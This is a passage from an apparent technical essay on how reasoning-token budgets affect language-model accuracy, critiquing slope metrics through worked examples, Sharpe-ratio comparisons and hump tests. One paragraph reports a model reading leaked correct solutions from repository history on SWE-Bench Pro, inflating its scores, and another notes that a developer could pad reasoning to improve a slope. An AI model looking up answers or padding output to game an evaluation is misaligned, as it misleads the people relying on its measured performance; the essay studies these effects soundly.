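| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 17% | 17% | 26% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 33% | 37% | 31% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 32% | 20% | 22% | not offered |

The relationship between effort and accuracy takes almost every shape in this table, but much of the variation is probably noise. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort scored 18% and 28%, a wider gap than the one between any two of its effort levels.

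Gemini 4 Neon's fall has better support because the researchers repeated that comparison on all 42 problems. On average, Neon recovered 37% of the lost performance at medium effort and 28% at xhigh. Yet it met the benchmark's threshold for success, recovering at least 75%, slightly more often at xhigh (24 of 84 attempts) than at medium (22). The average can fall while successes rise because a repair that makes a network worse gets a negative score. At xhigh, Neon averaged −11% on the 12 problems outside language and image classification.

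The time limit probably contributed to Neon's fall as well. On the nine problems, Neon typically ran the damaged network 14 times at xhigh and 21 times at medium, so the higher setting may have left less time for testing. When Neon was given two hours and many more test runs at xhigh, its average recovery rose from 25% to 83%.

### Where more reasoning helps

More computation raises scores on many difficult tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised FrontierMath scores by 11.7 points on average, although they used only 12 of its problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. But going beyond the usual budgets added only 0.3 points each on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, and HealthBench, a medical one.

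These curves could not have fallen, even when the models received no feedback on their answers, because each model was credited with the best answer it had submitted so far. In the condition without feedback, counting only the first or only the last submission lowered solve rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then abandoned it. Solve rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. The study is good evidence that larger budgets help models find correct answers, but weaker evidence that the final answer improves.

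Two other studies report rising accuracy without this complication. *PetriBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about systems whose state changes step by step, found that more reasoning effort consistently improved accuracy, with diminishing returns. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models had to find and reproduce particular sequences in long inputs. Every model did much worse with little or no reasoning, and GPT-5.4 improved clearly as it wrote more tokens. Both tasks require the model to search or to keep track of many intermediate results.

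A rising curve can also overstate the benefit of reasoning. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro left the correct solutions in the history of the code agents worked on. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol read the solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh dropped from 77.3% to 59.1%, which shows that some of the apparent gain from effort had come from looking up the answer.

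Gema and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on four standard sets of grade-school arithmetic problems, and accuracy hardly changed with the length of reasoning. One of the sets, GSM-IC, contains irrelevant details, but they are simpler than the distractors in the counting questions. The models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on the four sets, less than on the counting questions with mathematical distractors, so the experiment does not rule out a fall in accuracy at greater lengths. On tasks where larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones, accuracy also mostly stayed flat or rose as reasoning got longer.

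### How common negative scaling is

None of these studies sampled tasks at random, so they cannot show how often more reasoning lowers accuracy overall. Large falls in accuracy have appeared mainly on easy questions with tempting but irrelevant details, and on predictions where a model's first guess was better than its later reasoning. Even there, accuracy does not always fall. Gema and colleagues chose their tasks to reveal falls, but on the four tasks in their table of results, imposing longer reasoning lowered accuracy in only 10 of 36 cases. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell consistently only when the models chose how long to reason.

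Accuracy on routine math problems usually stays flat with more reasoning. It tends to rise on very hard math, long inputs and problems that require tracking many steps. Agents sometimes do worse at the highest effort level, but most of the measured drops are small enough to be due to chance, and a time limit can cause a drop that disappears when the agent has longer to work.

The strongest evidence of large falls in accuracy comes from models more than a year old. Results for models released in 2026 mostly show gains, plateaus or irregular changes. A typical scaling curve for a current model is therefore likely to rise and then flatten, perhaps with a small dip at the largest budget.

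## Ranking errors: how wasting more tokens can raise the score

When accuracy falls as models reason for longer, a slope metric can give the better score to the model that wastes more tokens. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram at the start of their 2025 paper on ARISE.

### Why a longer fall gets a better score

Suppose a model loses *d* percentage points of accuracy when it uses *T* thousand extra tokens. Its slope *s*, and the rate at which that slope changes with *T*, are

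$$s=-\frac{d}{T},\qquad \frac{ds}{dT}=\frac{d}{T^2}>0.$$

The second expression is positive, so for a given loss of accuracy, the slope rises towards zero as the model uses more tokens. Dividing by tokens is meant to make a gain count for less if it took more tokens, but it also makes a loss count for less.

Suppose models A and B both score 80% with 2,000 tokens. A's accuracy falls to 70% at 6,000 tokens, and B's falls to 70% at 22,000. A's slope is −10/4, or −2.5 points per 1,000 tokens, and B's is −10/20, or −0.5. A higher slope counts as better, so B ranks above A, although both lost 10 points and B used five times as many extra tokens. B's developer could raise its slope further by padding the reasoning with useless text. If B used 42,000 tokens and still scored 70%, its slope would be −0.25.

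A model can even lose more accuracy than another and still rank higher. Suppose C and D also start at 80% with 2,000 tokens. C loses 20 points over 50,000 extra tokens, a slope of −0.4 points per 1,000 tokens, while D loses 2 points over 1,000 extra tokens, a slope of −2.0. C lost ten times as much accuracy as D but used fifty times as many extra tokens, so it gets the better score.

Conversely, a small loss can get a very low score if it happens over few tokens. Two of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs were only 50 tokens apart, and a single question gave them a slope of −67 points per 1,000 tokens. A model whose accuracy fell from 100% to zero over 2,000 extra tokens would score better, at −50.

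Taking logarithms helps only in some cases. The next table gives the slope per token, the slope per doubling and the elasticity for all four invented models.

| Model | Accuracy | Tokens | Points per 1,000 tokens | Points per doubling | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% to 70% | 2,000 to 6,000 | −2.5 | −6.3 | −0.122 |
| B | 80% to 70% | 2,000 to 22,000 | −0.5 | −2.9 | −0.056 |
| C | 80% to 60% | 2,000 to 52,000 | −0.4 | −4.3 | −0.088 |
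| D | 80% to 78% | 2,000 to 3,000 | −2.0 | −3.4 | −0.062 |

The two logarithmic scores correctly rank D above C because logarithms compress large token counts. But they still rank B above A. They also rank B above D, which lost only 2 points and used far fewer tokens.

The problem also remains when the curve has more points. If every gap between budgets becomes five times as long and the accuracies stay the same, the pairwise, least-squares and median slopes all shrink to a fifth of their size, so a negative score moves closer to zero.

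Yin and colleagues illustrated this reversal but did not find it in their own results. They list slopes for 22 models on eight text benchmarks, and all 176 are positive. However, two of the seven methods that Muennighoff and colleagues compared had negative slopes.

### Any multiplied discount has the same fault

A slope multiplies the change in accuracy by 1/*T*. The same argument applies to any weight *w*(*T*) that is positive and shrinks as the number of extra tokens grows. With Δ for the change in accuracy, the score and its rate of change are

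$$S=\Delta\,w(T),\qquad \frac{dS}{dT}=\Delta\,w'(T).$$

Since the weight shrinks, *w*′ is negative. Extra tokens therefore lower the score when Δ is positive and raise it when Δ is negative. When Δ is zero, they have no effect, so a model that uses 1,000 extra tokens for no gain ties with one that uses 100,000. Accuracy levels off more often than it falls, so these ties may cause more trouble in practice than the reversal.

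Choosing a different discount does not solve the problem. For example, dividing the change in accuracy by the token ratio gives −10/3 = −3.3 for A and −10/11 = −0.9 for B, so B still ranks higher. A score can avoid the reversal by treating losses differently from gains, as ARISE does, or by subtracting a token penalty instead of multiplying by a discount.

A similar fault in the training of reasoning models can affect how they behave. DeepSeek trained R1 with a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. GRPO then divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.001 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.0001 if it has 10,000. Training therefore discourages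 long wrong answers less than short ones.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a "response-level length bias" and argues that it may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model, gave longer answers as training went on. *RL in Name Only* (2025) adds that much of the extra length comes from wrong answers, though people often take it as a sign that a model is learning to reason.

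The size and direction of the effect depend on the rest of the training method. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the bias as fairly minor in GRPO, because correct and incorrect answers have roughly equal influence there. In GSPO, a later method, a filtering step removes more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate, and because the division favors short ones, the model's responses can keep getting shorter. Liu, Yin and colleagues canceled the division by multiplying each answer's contribution by its length. On AIME24, this raised accuracy by up to 6.9% compared with GSPO.

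### Negative Sharpe ratios

Investors have dealt with the same problem for decades. The Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe introduced in 1966, measures a fund's return relative to its risk. It divides the fund's excess return (its return above that of a safe asset such as Treasury bills) by its volatility (the standard deviation of those excess returns).

Suppose two funds both earn 5 percentage points less than Treasury bills, one with a volatility of 10% and the other with 20%. Their Sharpe ratios are −0.5 and −0.25, so the more volatile fund ranks higher. CFA Institute's *Refining the Sharpe Ratio* (2010), a summary of an article on the problem, describes a case like that of models C and D, in which a fund with a lower return and higher volatility has a higher ratio than the other fund.

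In *The Sharpe Ratio's Market Climate Bias*, Scholz and Wilkens (2005) found a related pattern among 532 US equity funds from 1994 to 2004. Poorly diversified funds, which carry their own risk on top of the market's, tended to rank higher when the market was falling and lower when it was rising.

Israelsen (2005), in *A refinement to the Sharpe ratio and information ratio*, changed the denominator so that the ratio would rank funds correctly when excess returns are negative. Kaucic, Piccotto and colleagues (2022), in *A hybrid level-based learning swarm algorithm with mutation operator*, cite Israelsen on the problem and write a modified ratio, with *e* for the excess return and σ for the volatility, as

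$$\frac{e}{\sigma^{\operatorname{sign}(e)}}.$$

The exponent is 1 when the excess return is positive, which leaves the ordinary Sharpe ratio. When it is negative, the exponent is −1, and dividing by σ<sup>−1</sup> means multiplying by σ. The two funds then score −5 × 10 = −50 and −5 × 20 = −100, so the less volatile one ranks higher. ARISE uses the same kind of exponent.

Applying this correction to the slope gives −10 × 4 = −40 for A and −10 × 20 = −200 for B, which puts them in the right order. But it can give too much weight to tokens. A model that loses 1 point over 50,000 extra tokens would score −50, below a model that loses 20 points over 2,000 extra tokens (−40). Anyone who cares much about accuracy would prefer the first model.

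The corrected slope also measures gains in points per thousand tokens but losses in points multiplied by thousands of tokens. If researchers counted single tokens instead of thousands, every positive score would become 1,000 times smaller and every negative score 1,000 times larger in magnitude. The ranking on one benchmark would not change, but a model's average over several benchmarks could go from positive to negative. A token ratio avoids this problem because it has no units.

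### When a slow fall is a good sign

Not everyone agrees that negative Sharpe ratios mislead. CFA Institute's *Sharpe Ratio and the Information Ratio* calls them "uninformative", while Akeda argues in *Another Interpretation of Negative Sharpe Ratio* that investors can use the ratio whatever its sign.

In *Morningstar's Performance Measures*, Sharpe defends this ranking for investors who can combine a fund with Treasury bills. An investor who put half their money in the more volatile fund from the example and half in Treasury bills would have a volatility of 10% and earn 2.5 points less than Treasury bills alone. The steadier fund has the same volatility but earns 5 points less than Treasury bills, so the fund with the higher ratio is the better choice for this investor. But for someone who must put everything in one fund and cannot borrow or lend, Sharpe considers a measure that subtracts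 a penalty for risk almost certainly preferable.

The best defense of negative slopes is similarly that a model that loses little accuracy per extra token is robust to long reasoning, which is worth knowing when a user cannot control exactly how long the model will reason. B loses half a point for every 1,000 extra tokens. If its accuracy falls in a straight line, it still scores 78% at 6,000 tokens, where A has dropped to 70%. In that case, B is more robust over the range both curves cover and deserves the higher score.

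But accuracy may not fall in a straight line. B might lose all 10 points by 6,000 tokens and then stay at 70%, in which case it is no more robust than A. We can't tell these possibilities apart from two measurements, so we would have to test B at about 6,000 tokens. Investors don't have this problem, because putting half as much money in a fund halves both the excess return and the volatility.

A user could create a straight line artificially by running B at its larger budget on a random fifth of the questions and at its smaller budget on the rest. On average, B would use 4,000 extra tokens and lose 2 points. But there would be no reason to do this, since using the smaller budget for every question would take fewer tokens and be more accurate.

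The defense fails when people use the slope to measure efficiency, the accuracy a model gets for the tokens it uses. At their larger budgets, A and B both score 70%, but B uses 16,000 more tokens. C is less accurate than D at its larger budget and also uses more tokens. No trade-off between accuracy and token use can justify preferring B's result to A's, or C's to D's.

Another defense of the Sharpe ratio does not carry over to reasoning models. According to Scholz and Wilkens, McLeod and van Vuuren argue that the fund with the highest ratio is the most likely to beat a risk-free investment. When a fund's expected excess return is negative, higher volatility improves its chance of a lucky gain. But thinking tokens measure how much computation a model used, not how widely its results vary, so a higher token count does not imply a better chance of a lucky gain.

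### Which comparisons are safe

Slopes are safest for comparing two gains from the same starting point. If one model gains at least as much accuracy as another and uses no more extra tokens, its slope is at least as high. This does not hold for losses, as C and D show.

Two models' accuracy losses are comparable if their curves cover the same range of tokens. The slopes then have the same denominator, so they rank the models in the same order as the losses do.

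Evaluations often do not meet this condition. Yin and colleagues varied the effort level for OpenAI's models, but for most of the others they compared thinking with no thinking. Each model therefore covered its own range of tokens. If two models in a study like this had negative slopes, those slopes would not show which was more robust. The researchers would need to compare the models' accuracies at budgets where both used similar numbers of tokens.

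When that is not possible, it is better to compare accuracy and tokens separately. If one model loses less accuracy and uses fewer extra tokens, it has wasted less, whatever the slopes are. If it loses less accuracy but uses more extra tokens, the choice depends on how many more tokens the user would accept to limit the loss of accuracy, which a slope does not take into account.

If each curve has only two points, a gain always ranks above a loss, because a gain has a positive slope and a loss has a negative one. With three or more points, the sign of the slope is less reliable.

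## Sign errors: how a curve that ends in decline gets a positive slope

The slope of a curve with three or more points can be positive even though accuracy falls at the largest budgets, for two separate reasons. In the pairwise slope, two neighboring budgets can outweigh all the others, which a different way of averaging would fix. Also, any straight line fitted to a curve that rises and then falls combines the rise and the fall into one slope, and changing the average does not prevent this.

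### Two neighboring budgets outweigh the rest

Suppose a model scores 50% with 1,000 tokens, 60% with 2,000 and 45% with 16,000. Its accuracy ends 15 points below its peak and 5 points below where it started, yet its pairwise slope is +2.9 points per 1,000 tokens.

The three pairs have slopes of +10 (1,000 to 2,000 tokens), −1.07 (2,000 to 16,000) and −0.33 (1,000 to 16,000). The first pair covers only a fifteenth of the range, but it counts as much as the others and its slope is much steeper. Least squares weights the pairs by the squared token gap, in the ratio 1 to 196 to 225, and gives a slope of −0.65. The median pairwise slope is also negative, at −0.33.

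Moving the middle budget can change the sign of the pairwise slope. If accuracy falls in a straight line after 2,000 tokens, the model would score 53.6% with 8,000 tokens. A researcher who tested 1,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens would then get a pairwise slope of −0.30 for the same model.

Close pairs also magnify noise. Yin and colleagues prove that the pairwise slope always lies between −1/δ and +1/δ, where δ is the smallest token gap between any two points. Accuracy, as a fraction, can change by at most 1, and every gap is at least δ, so each pair's slope lies within these limits, and so does the average of those slopes. The limit is 100 percentage points per 1,000 tokens when the smallest gap is 1,000 tokens, and 2,000 percentage points per 1,000 tokens when the smallest gap is 50.

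Real scores are far from these limits, but the same reasoning shows how much damage a small error can do. If there are *n* runs and one of the two closest has an error of *e* in its accuracy, that pair alone shifts the score by

$$\frac{e}{\delta\binom{n}{2}}.$$

The GPQA Diamond benchmark has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a point. If two runs are 50 tokens apart and differ by three questions, the slope between them is about 30 points per 1,000 tokens. Eight runs form 28 pairs, so this one pair moves the average by about 1.1, which is more than many entire scores.

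Close pairs often arise by accident, because models do not use the number of tokens requested. Muennighoff and colleagues tested token-conditional control, which asks for a maximum number of tokens. Two of their runs ended up only 50 tokens apart, and that pair turned the pairwise slope negative, at −4.8 points per 1,000 tokens. One more correct answer in the longer run would have made the slope +0.1.

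Errors in the token counts also affect the slope. Yin and colleagues added random noise to the token counts for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on competition math without changing the accuracies. When the standard deviation of the noise was 30% of the average count, the standard deviation of the pairwise slope was 31% of its mean.

### One line through a rise and a fall

Spacing the budgets well does not prevent the other kind of sign error. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *When More Thinking Hurts*. They tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500. They extended or cut off the thinking with budget forcing. The models always chose the most likely next token, which is meant to make their answers repeatable. The benchmarks were MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and 60 competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025.

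The paper gives R1-32B's accuracy on GPQA Diamond at seven of the 32 budgets.

| Budget (tokens) | Accuracy | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 41.4% | |
| 4,000 | 48.2% | +6.8 |
| 6,000 | 52.5% | +4.3 |
| 8,000 | 54.8% | +2.3 |
| 10,000 | 55.6% | +0.8 |
| 12,000 | 54.9% | −0.7 |
| 16,000 | 53.1% | −1.8 |

Accuracy falls by 2.5 points after 10,000 tokens, but every slope calculated from the whole table is positive. The next table compares these slopes with those for the three-point example.

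| Score | Three-point example | R1-32B on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise slope (points per 1,000 tokens) | +2.9 | +0.95 |
| Least-squares slope (points per 1,000 tokens) | −0.65 | +0.76 |
| Median pairwise slope (points per 1,000 tokens) | −0.33 | +0.84 |
| Slope per doubling (points) | −2.1 | +4.4 |

In the three-point example, only the pairwise slope is positive, so the error comes from how it weights the pairs. On GPQA Diamond, the scores agree because 17 of the 21 pairs slope upward. Over the last three budgets alone, the pairwise slope is −0.41.

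The positive scores are calculated correctly. R1-32B was 11.7 points more accurate with 16,000 tokens than with 2,000, and a slope for the whole range should reflect that. But someone who already uses 10,000 tokens and is considering 16,000 needs to know how accuracy changes between those two budgets. The positive slope for the whole range could lead them to increase the budget, even though the measurements suggest staying at 10,000.

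A much larger fall might not change the slope's sign. If accuracy kept falling at its final rate, it would reach 45.9% at 32,000 tokens, almost 10 points below its peak. With this eighth point added, the least-squares slope would be about −0.02, but the pairwise slope would still be +0.65 and the slope per doubling +1.6.

The AIME results follow the same pattern. R1-32B and s1-32B were both most accurate with 12,000 tokens and did worse with 16,000. Their least-squares slopes over the six budgets that the paper lists from 2,000 tokens upward are still positive, at +1.1 and +0.7 respectively.

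A positive slope can look suspicious without being a sign error. Yin and colleagues criticize the pairwise slope for staying positive when many correct answers become wrong, but most of their curves had only two points, so a positive slope correctly reflected a rise in average accuracy. A sign error is possible for the models they tested at three effort levels (low, medium and high), such as gpt-oss-20b.

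### The choice of budgets can decide the sign

The choice of smallest budget can affect the slope as much as the model's behavior at the largest budget. The next table shows the slopes for R1-32B on GPQA Diamond, recalculated as the smallest budgets are left out one at a time. Every row includes the same fall in accuracy between 10,000 and 16,000 tokens.

| Budgets included | Pairwise slope | Least-squares slope |
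|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 16,000 | +0.95 | +0.76 |
| 4,000 to 16,000 | +0.51 | +0.35 |
| 6,000 to 16,000 | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| 10,000 to 16,000 | −0.41 | −0.42 |

A study of R1-32B that started at 2,000 tokens would report that more reasoning raises accuracy, while one that started at 8,000 would report that more reasoning lowers it, even though both used correct data.

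This makes it easy to get a positive slope by including very small caps. Wu found that caps of 500 to 8,000 tokens accounted for most of the rise in s1's curve, so the slope of the whole curve mostly measures the harm from cutting reasoning short. The left side of Zhou and colleagues' curves has the same problem.

The sign of a slope can also depend on the mix of easy and hard questions in the benchmark. On MATH-500, Zhou and colleagues found that R1-32B did best with about 1,000 tokens on the easiest problems and 7,500 on the hardest. A range that starts at 2,000 tokens would miss the rise in accuracy on the easiest problems but include most of it on the hardest.

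Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test whether a drug's effect grows with the dose. Hothorn (2023), in *Tests for strict monotonic trend in bio-medical dose-response relationships*, warns that conventional tests can show a significant upward trend because of a strong effect at the highest dose, even if low doses have the opposite effect. With reasoning models the order is usually reversed, and a strong rise in accuracy at small reasoning budgets hides a fall at large ones.

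### Why a logarithmic axis does not fix the sign

Putting tokens on a logarithmic axis makes sense when budgets double from one run to the next, but it does not fix either kind of sign error. In the three-point example, the sign still depends on how the pairs of points are weighted. The least-squares slope per doubling is negative, as it was per token, but the pairwise slope, which weights all pairs equally, is +1.25 points per doubling.

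The same thing happens in the scores that Muennighoff and colleagues published. Those scores are in points per doubling of the token count, and no per-token unit fits them. Applying the pairwise formula to the logarithms of the token counts reproduces all five scores that can be checked against the paper's appendix. Even on this scale, the published score of −24 for token-conditional control is negative only because two of the runs were 50 tokens apart. The other nine pairs average about +10.

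On a curve that rises and then falls, using the logarithm of the token budget can make the sign error worse, because it stretches the distances between small budgets and compresses those between large ones. On GPQA Diamond, the step from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens is one doubling, while the whole decline from 10,000 to 16,000 covers only about two-thirds of a doubling.

### Separate slopes before and after the peak

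A more direct remedy is to fit one line up to the peak and another from the peak onward. For R1-32B on GPQA Diamond, the least-squares slopes are +1.75 points per 1,000 tokens up to 10,000 tokens and −0.42 after that. Together they describe the curve much better than the single slope of +0.76.

However, choosing the peak from the same data used to measure the fall exaggerates the fall. Suppose a model's true accuracy is identical at seven budgets and the measurements differ only through independent noise. The highest measurement is equally likely to be at any of the seven budgets, so six times out of seven it comes before the last one, and accuracy appears to decline after it. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the questions to find the peak and the other half to measure the change after it.

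The peak's location may also be uncertain. R1-32B's accuracies at 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 tokens differ by at most 0.8 points, or less than two questions, so a slightly different set of questions could easily have put the peak at 8,000 or 12,000 tokens.

Confidence intervals help show whether a fall is larger than the noise. On GPQA Diamond, 2.5 points is about five questions. Even if R1-32B lost five correct answers and gained none, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time, assuming each change was equally likely to go either way. If it lost ten and gained five, the figure would be 30%. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared models trained on different data, their 95% intervals for differences on this benchmark were about 15 points wide. Intervals for one model at two budgets should usually be narrower, because fewer answers change.

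Zhou and colleagues report that R1-32B's accuracy on AIME falls by 0.9 points between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, with a 95% interval of −1.4 to −0.4. These figures are hard to reconcile with the study's design. Each of the 60 problems is worth 1.7 points, so a single run at each budget could not produce a change of 0.9, and resampling the problems should give a much wider interval. Four of the seven accuracies on GPQA Diamond also do not correspond to a whole number of questions out of 198. Averaging over several runs could explain these figures, but the paper does not describe repeated runs. The curves are useful for showing how slopes behave, but they are weaker evidence that accuracy really fell.

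An interval around the slope of the whole curve would not reveal a decline. Testing the model on more questions would narrow the interval, but the slope would still combine the rise with the fall.

### Tests for a hump

Social scientists have long debated how to test whether a relationship rises and then falls. They usually fit a parabola and check whether it bends downward. Lind and Mehlum (2010), in *With or Without U?*, argue that this test is flawed and derive a stricter one. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, objects that such refinements still work only if the true curve is a parabola. In some realistic simulations, fitting a parabola indicated a hump every time, even though none existed.

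Scaling curves are especially likely to cause this error, because they often rise steeply and then flatten. Suppose accuracy is 50% with 1,000 tokens and rises 5 points with each doubling, reaching 70% with 16,000. The best-fitting parabola peaks at about 14,250 tokens and then declines, even though accuracy never falls.

*Bending Over Backwards* (Simonsohn, 2025) explains that a parabola fitted to a steep early rise and the flattening after it has to turn down, because it cannot stay flat. In the paper's example, a survey, employees' creativity appeared to peak at moderate use of AI. The curve was steepest among the employees who used AI least, and leaving them out made the apparent decline disappear.

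Simonsohn's alternative, the two-lines test, fits one line to the low values and another to the high values. It finds a hump only if the first line slopes up, the second slopes down, and both slopes are statistically significant. The lines do not have to meet, because each one estimates the average slope on its side. An algorithm chooses the dividing point to strengthen the weaker of the two lines. In the creativity survey, the test found no significant hump (p = 0.81). An early version gave false positives about 20% of the time in a case where the noise was larger on one side, and Simonsohn corrected this with standard errors that allow for unequal noise.

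The two-lines test needs more data than most scaling curves provide. Each line needs at least two points, so the test cannot work on a curve with only low, medium and high effort settings. Even seven points are too few for a dependable result. Splitting the GPQA Diamond curve between 8,000 and 10,000 tokens gives slopes of +2.2 and −0.42. Fitting both lines in one regression, as in Simonsohn's procedure, gives a p-value of 0.26 for the decline with ordinary standard errors. Fitting the last three points separately gives 0.04, because they happen to lie almost exactly on a line.

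Neither p-value takes the number of questions into account, so the same seven percentages would give the same p-values for a benchmark of 20 questions or 20,000. A test on individual answers would be better. Zhou and colleagues' design produces 6,336 answers for each model on GPQA Diamond (198 questions at 32 budgets). The analysis would have to account for the correlation between answers to the same question.

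Drug researchers use another kind of test, for what they call an umbrella pattern. The documentation for PMCMRplus' *mackWolfeTest* describes one for effects that grow with the dose until toxicity reduces them, which works whether or not the researcher knows the peak in advance. *Proposed Nonparametric Tests for the Umbrella Alternative in a Mixed Design* cites an extension by Kim and Kim (1992) for grouped data, which would suit an evaluation that uses the same questions at every budget. But the umbrella pattern includes curves that rise and then level off, so a significant result can come entirely from the rise.

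When a curve has only a few points, the clearest check for a decline is to compare accuracy at the apparent peak with accuracy at the largest budget. Researchers can run both budgets again on new questions and count how many answers change from wrong to right and from right to wrong. This comparison uses only those two budgets, so gains at smaller ones can't offset the decline as they can in a fitted line.

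## Whether the extra tokens cause the fall

A measured fall in accuracy does not show that extra thinking caused it. A slope can be negative even if no answer got worse. It can also be positive when thinking for longer than usual never helped. The meaning of a slope depends on why some answers were longer than others and on which answers the curve includes.

### Hard questions draw long answers

Models write more on hard questions and get more of them wrong, so longer answers seem to lower accuracy when researchers pool answers to different questions. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and every answer takes either 2,000 or 8,000 tokens.

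| Questions | Short answers | Correct | Long answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 72 (90%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Hard | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| All | 100 | 80 (80%) | 100 | 59 (59%) |

The long answers are more accurate than the short ones on both easy and hard questions. But most of the long answers are to hard questions, so overall accuracy drops from 80% for short answers to 59% for long ones, a slope of −3.5 points per 1,000 tokens. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

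The differences in length are large. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) collected 20 answers to each question from four models and divided the questions into thirds by success rate. On competition math, R1-32B averaged 5,300 thinking tokens on the easiest third and 15,700 on the hardest.

Pooled comparisons are therefore weak evidence about cause. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that two models' wrong answers on a set of math problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens, while their correct answers averaged fewer than 3,000. The paper acknowledges that the models may have recognized harder problems and written more, or that the extra length may itself have introduced errors.

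### Wrong attempts at the same question run longer

Comparing several answers to the same question holds difficulty constant. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected five answers to each question from each of six open-weight models, using three math benchmarks and GPQA Diamond, and ranked each set of five by length. The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest, but accuracy varied much less, and in some cases it fell as length increased. On questions that a model got right in some attempts and wrong in others, the correct answers were shorter on average for every model and benchmark.

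With 20 answers per question, Hassid and colleagues found larger differences. R1-32B scored 80% on AIME 2024 when they counted only the shortest answer to each question, 72% with a random answer and 53% with the longest. On GPQA Diamond, however, the largest model they tested scored 76% with either the shortest answer or a random one, and 63% with the longest. On the hardest third of that benchmark, correct answers were slightly longer than wrong ones for three of the four models.

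Very short answers can also do badly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) scaled the lengths separately for each problem and found that accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found a similar pattern, but only on questions that the model sometimes got right. Length made little difference on the easiest and hardest questions.

None of this shows that length causes errors. A model that starts with a bad approach has to backtrack, which makes its answer longer, and it is also less likely to get the question right. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) supports this explanation. Among answers to the same question, shorter ones tended to be more accurate, but the share of steps spent on failed attempts predicted accuracy more consistently than length did.

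*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares answers that follow the same plan. For one version of Qwen3, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 in ordinary samples and about zero among answers with the same plan. But a larger budget often lets a model try a different plan, which this comparison leaves out, so it shows only that using more words to carry out a plan does little harm.

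Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of further reasoning more directly. They used "Wait" or "Alternatively" to make the models continue from their finished solutions to AIME problems for 40 more rounds. The accuracy of QwQ and the smallest R1 model fell steadily. Three other models, including R1-32B, improved at first and then fluctuated. The correct answers of these three models had also been shorter than their wrong ones, so someone comparing natural lengths would have wrongly predicted a fall in accuracy over the first few rounds.

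### Why rejection sampling gave a falling curve

Selection by length also explains the negative slope that Muennighoff and colleagues found for rejection sampling, which discards answers until one is short enough. Accuracy fell as the token limit rose. Their model needed an average of 655 attempts per question to get under the strictest limit, 3,500 tokens, and just one to get under 16,000. On one question they examined, the model was right with a limit of 4,000 tokens and wrong with a limit of 8,000. The shorter answer went directly to the correct approach, while the longer one backtracked a lot.

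A higher limit let in the attempts that had gone badly, rather than making the model think for longer. This can reverse the slope. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a question find the right approach immediately, take 3,000 tokens and are correct 90% of the time. The other half start badly and take 10,000 tokens. They are correct 40% of the time if they finish, but only 10% if they have to answer after 4,000 tokens.

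| Method | Limit of 4,000 tokens | Limit of 16,000 tokens | Slope (points per 1,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 90% (average 3,000 tokens) | 65% (average 6,500) | −7.1 |
| Cap that forces an answer | 50% (average 3,500 tokens) | 65% (average 6,500) | +5.0 |

Thinking for longer raises the accuracy of this model's slow attempts from 10% to 40%. This gain is visible when a cap is used, but not with rejection sampling.

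Rejection sampling also distorts the horizontal axis, which counts only the tokens of the answer the researchers kept. Even if the software had stopped every failed attempt at 3,500 tokens, 655 attempts would have used about 2.3 million tokens per question.

Choosing short answers can still be useful. Hassid and colleagues ran several attempts in parallel, stopped the rest once three had finished, and took a vote among those three. This usually beat a vote among all the attempts and used fewer tokens. The method works because short answers are more likely to be correct, whatever the reason, so its success does not show that capping a single chain would raise accuracy.

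### Chains that are still running

Some accuracy curves include only the chains of reasoning that are still running at each token count. Chains that finish early are mostly correct and drop out of the average, so such a curve can fall even if no answer gets worse.

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, a November 2026 paper, separates this effect from real changes in the answers. Let *A*(*T*) be 1 if a chain would give the correct answer when forced to stop after *T* tokens, and 0 otherwise. Let τ be the length at which the chain ends, and *M*(*T*) the accuracy among chains still running at *T*. For a later point *T*′,

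$$M(T')-M(T)=\underbrace{E[A(T')-A(T)\mid\tau\ge T']}_{\text{change within the same chains}}+\underbrace{E[A(T)\mid\tau\ge T']-E[A(T)\mid\tau\ge T]}_{\text{change in the mix of chains}}.$$

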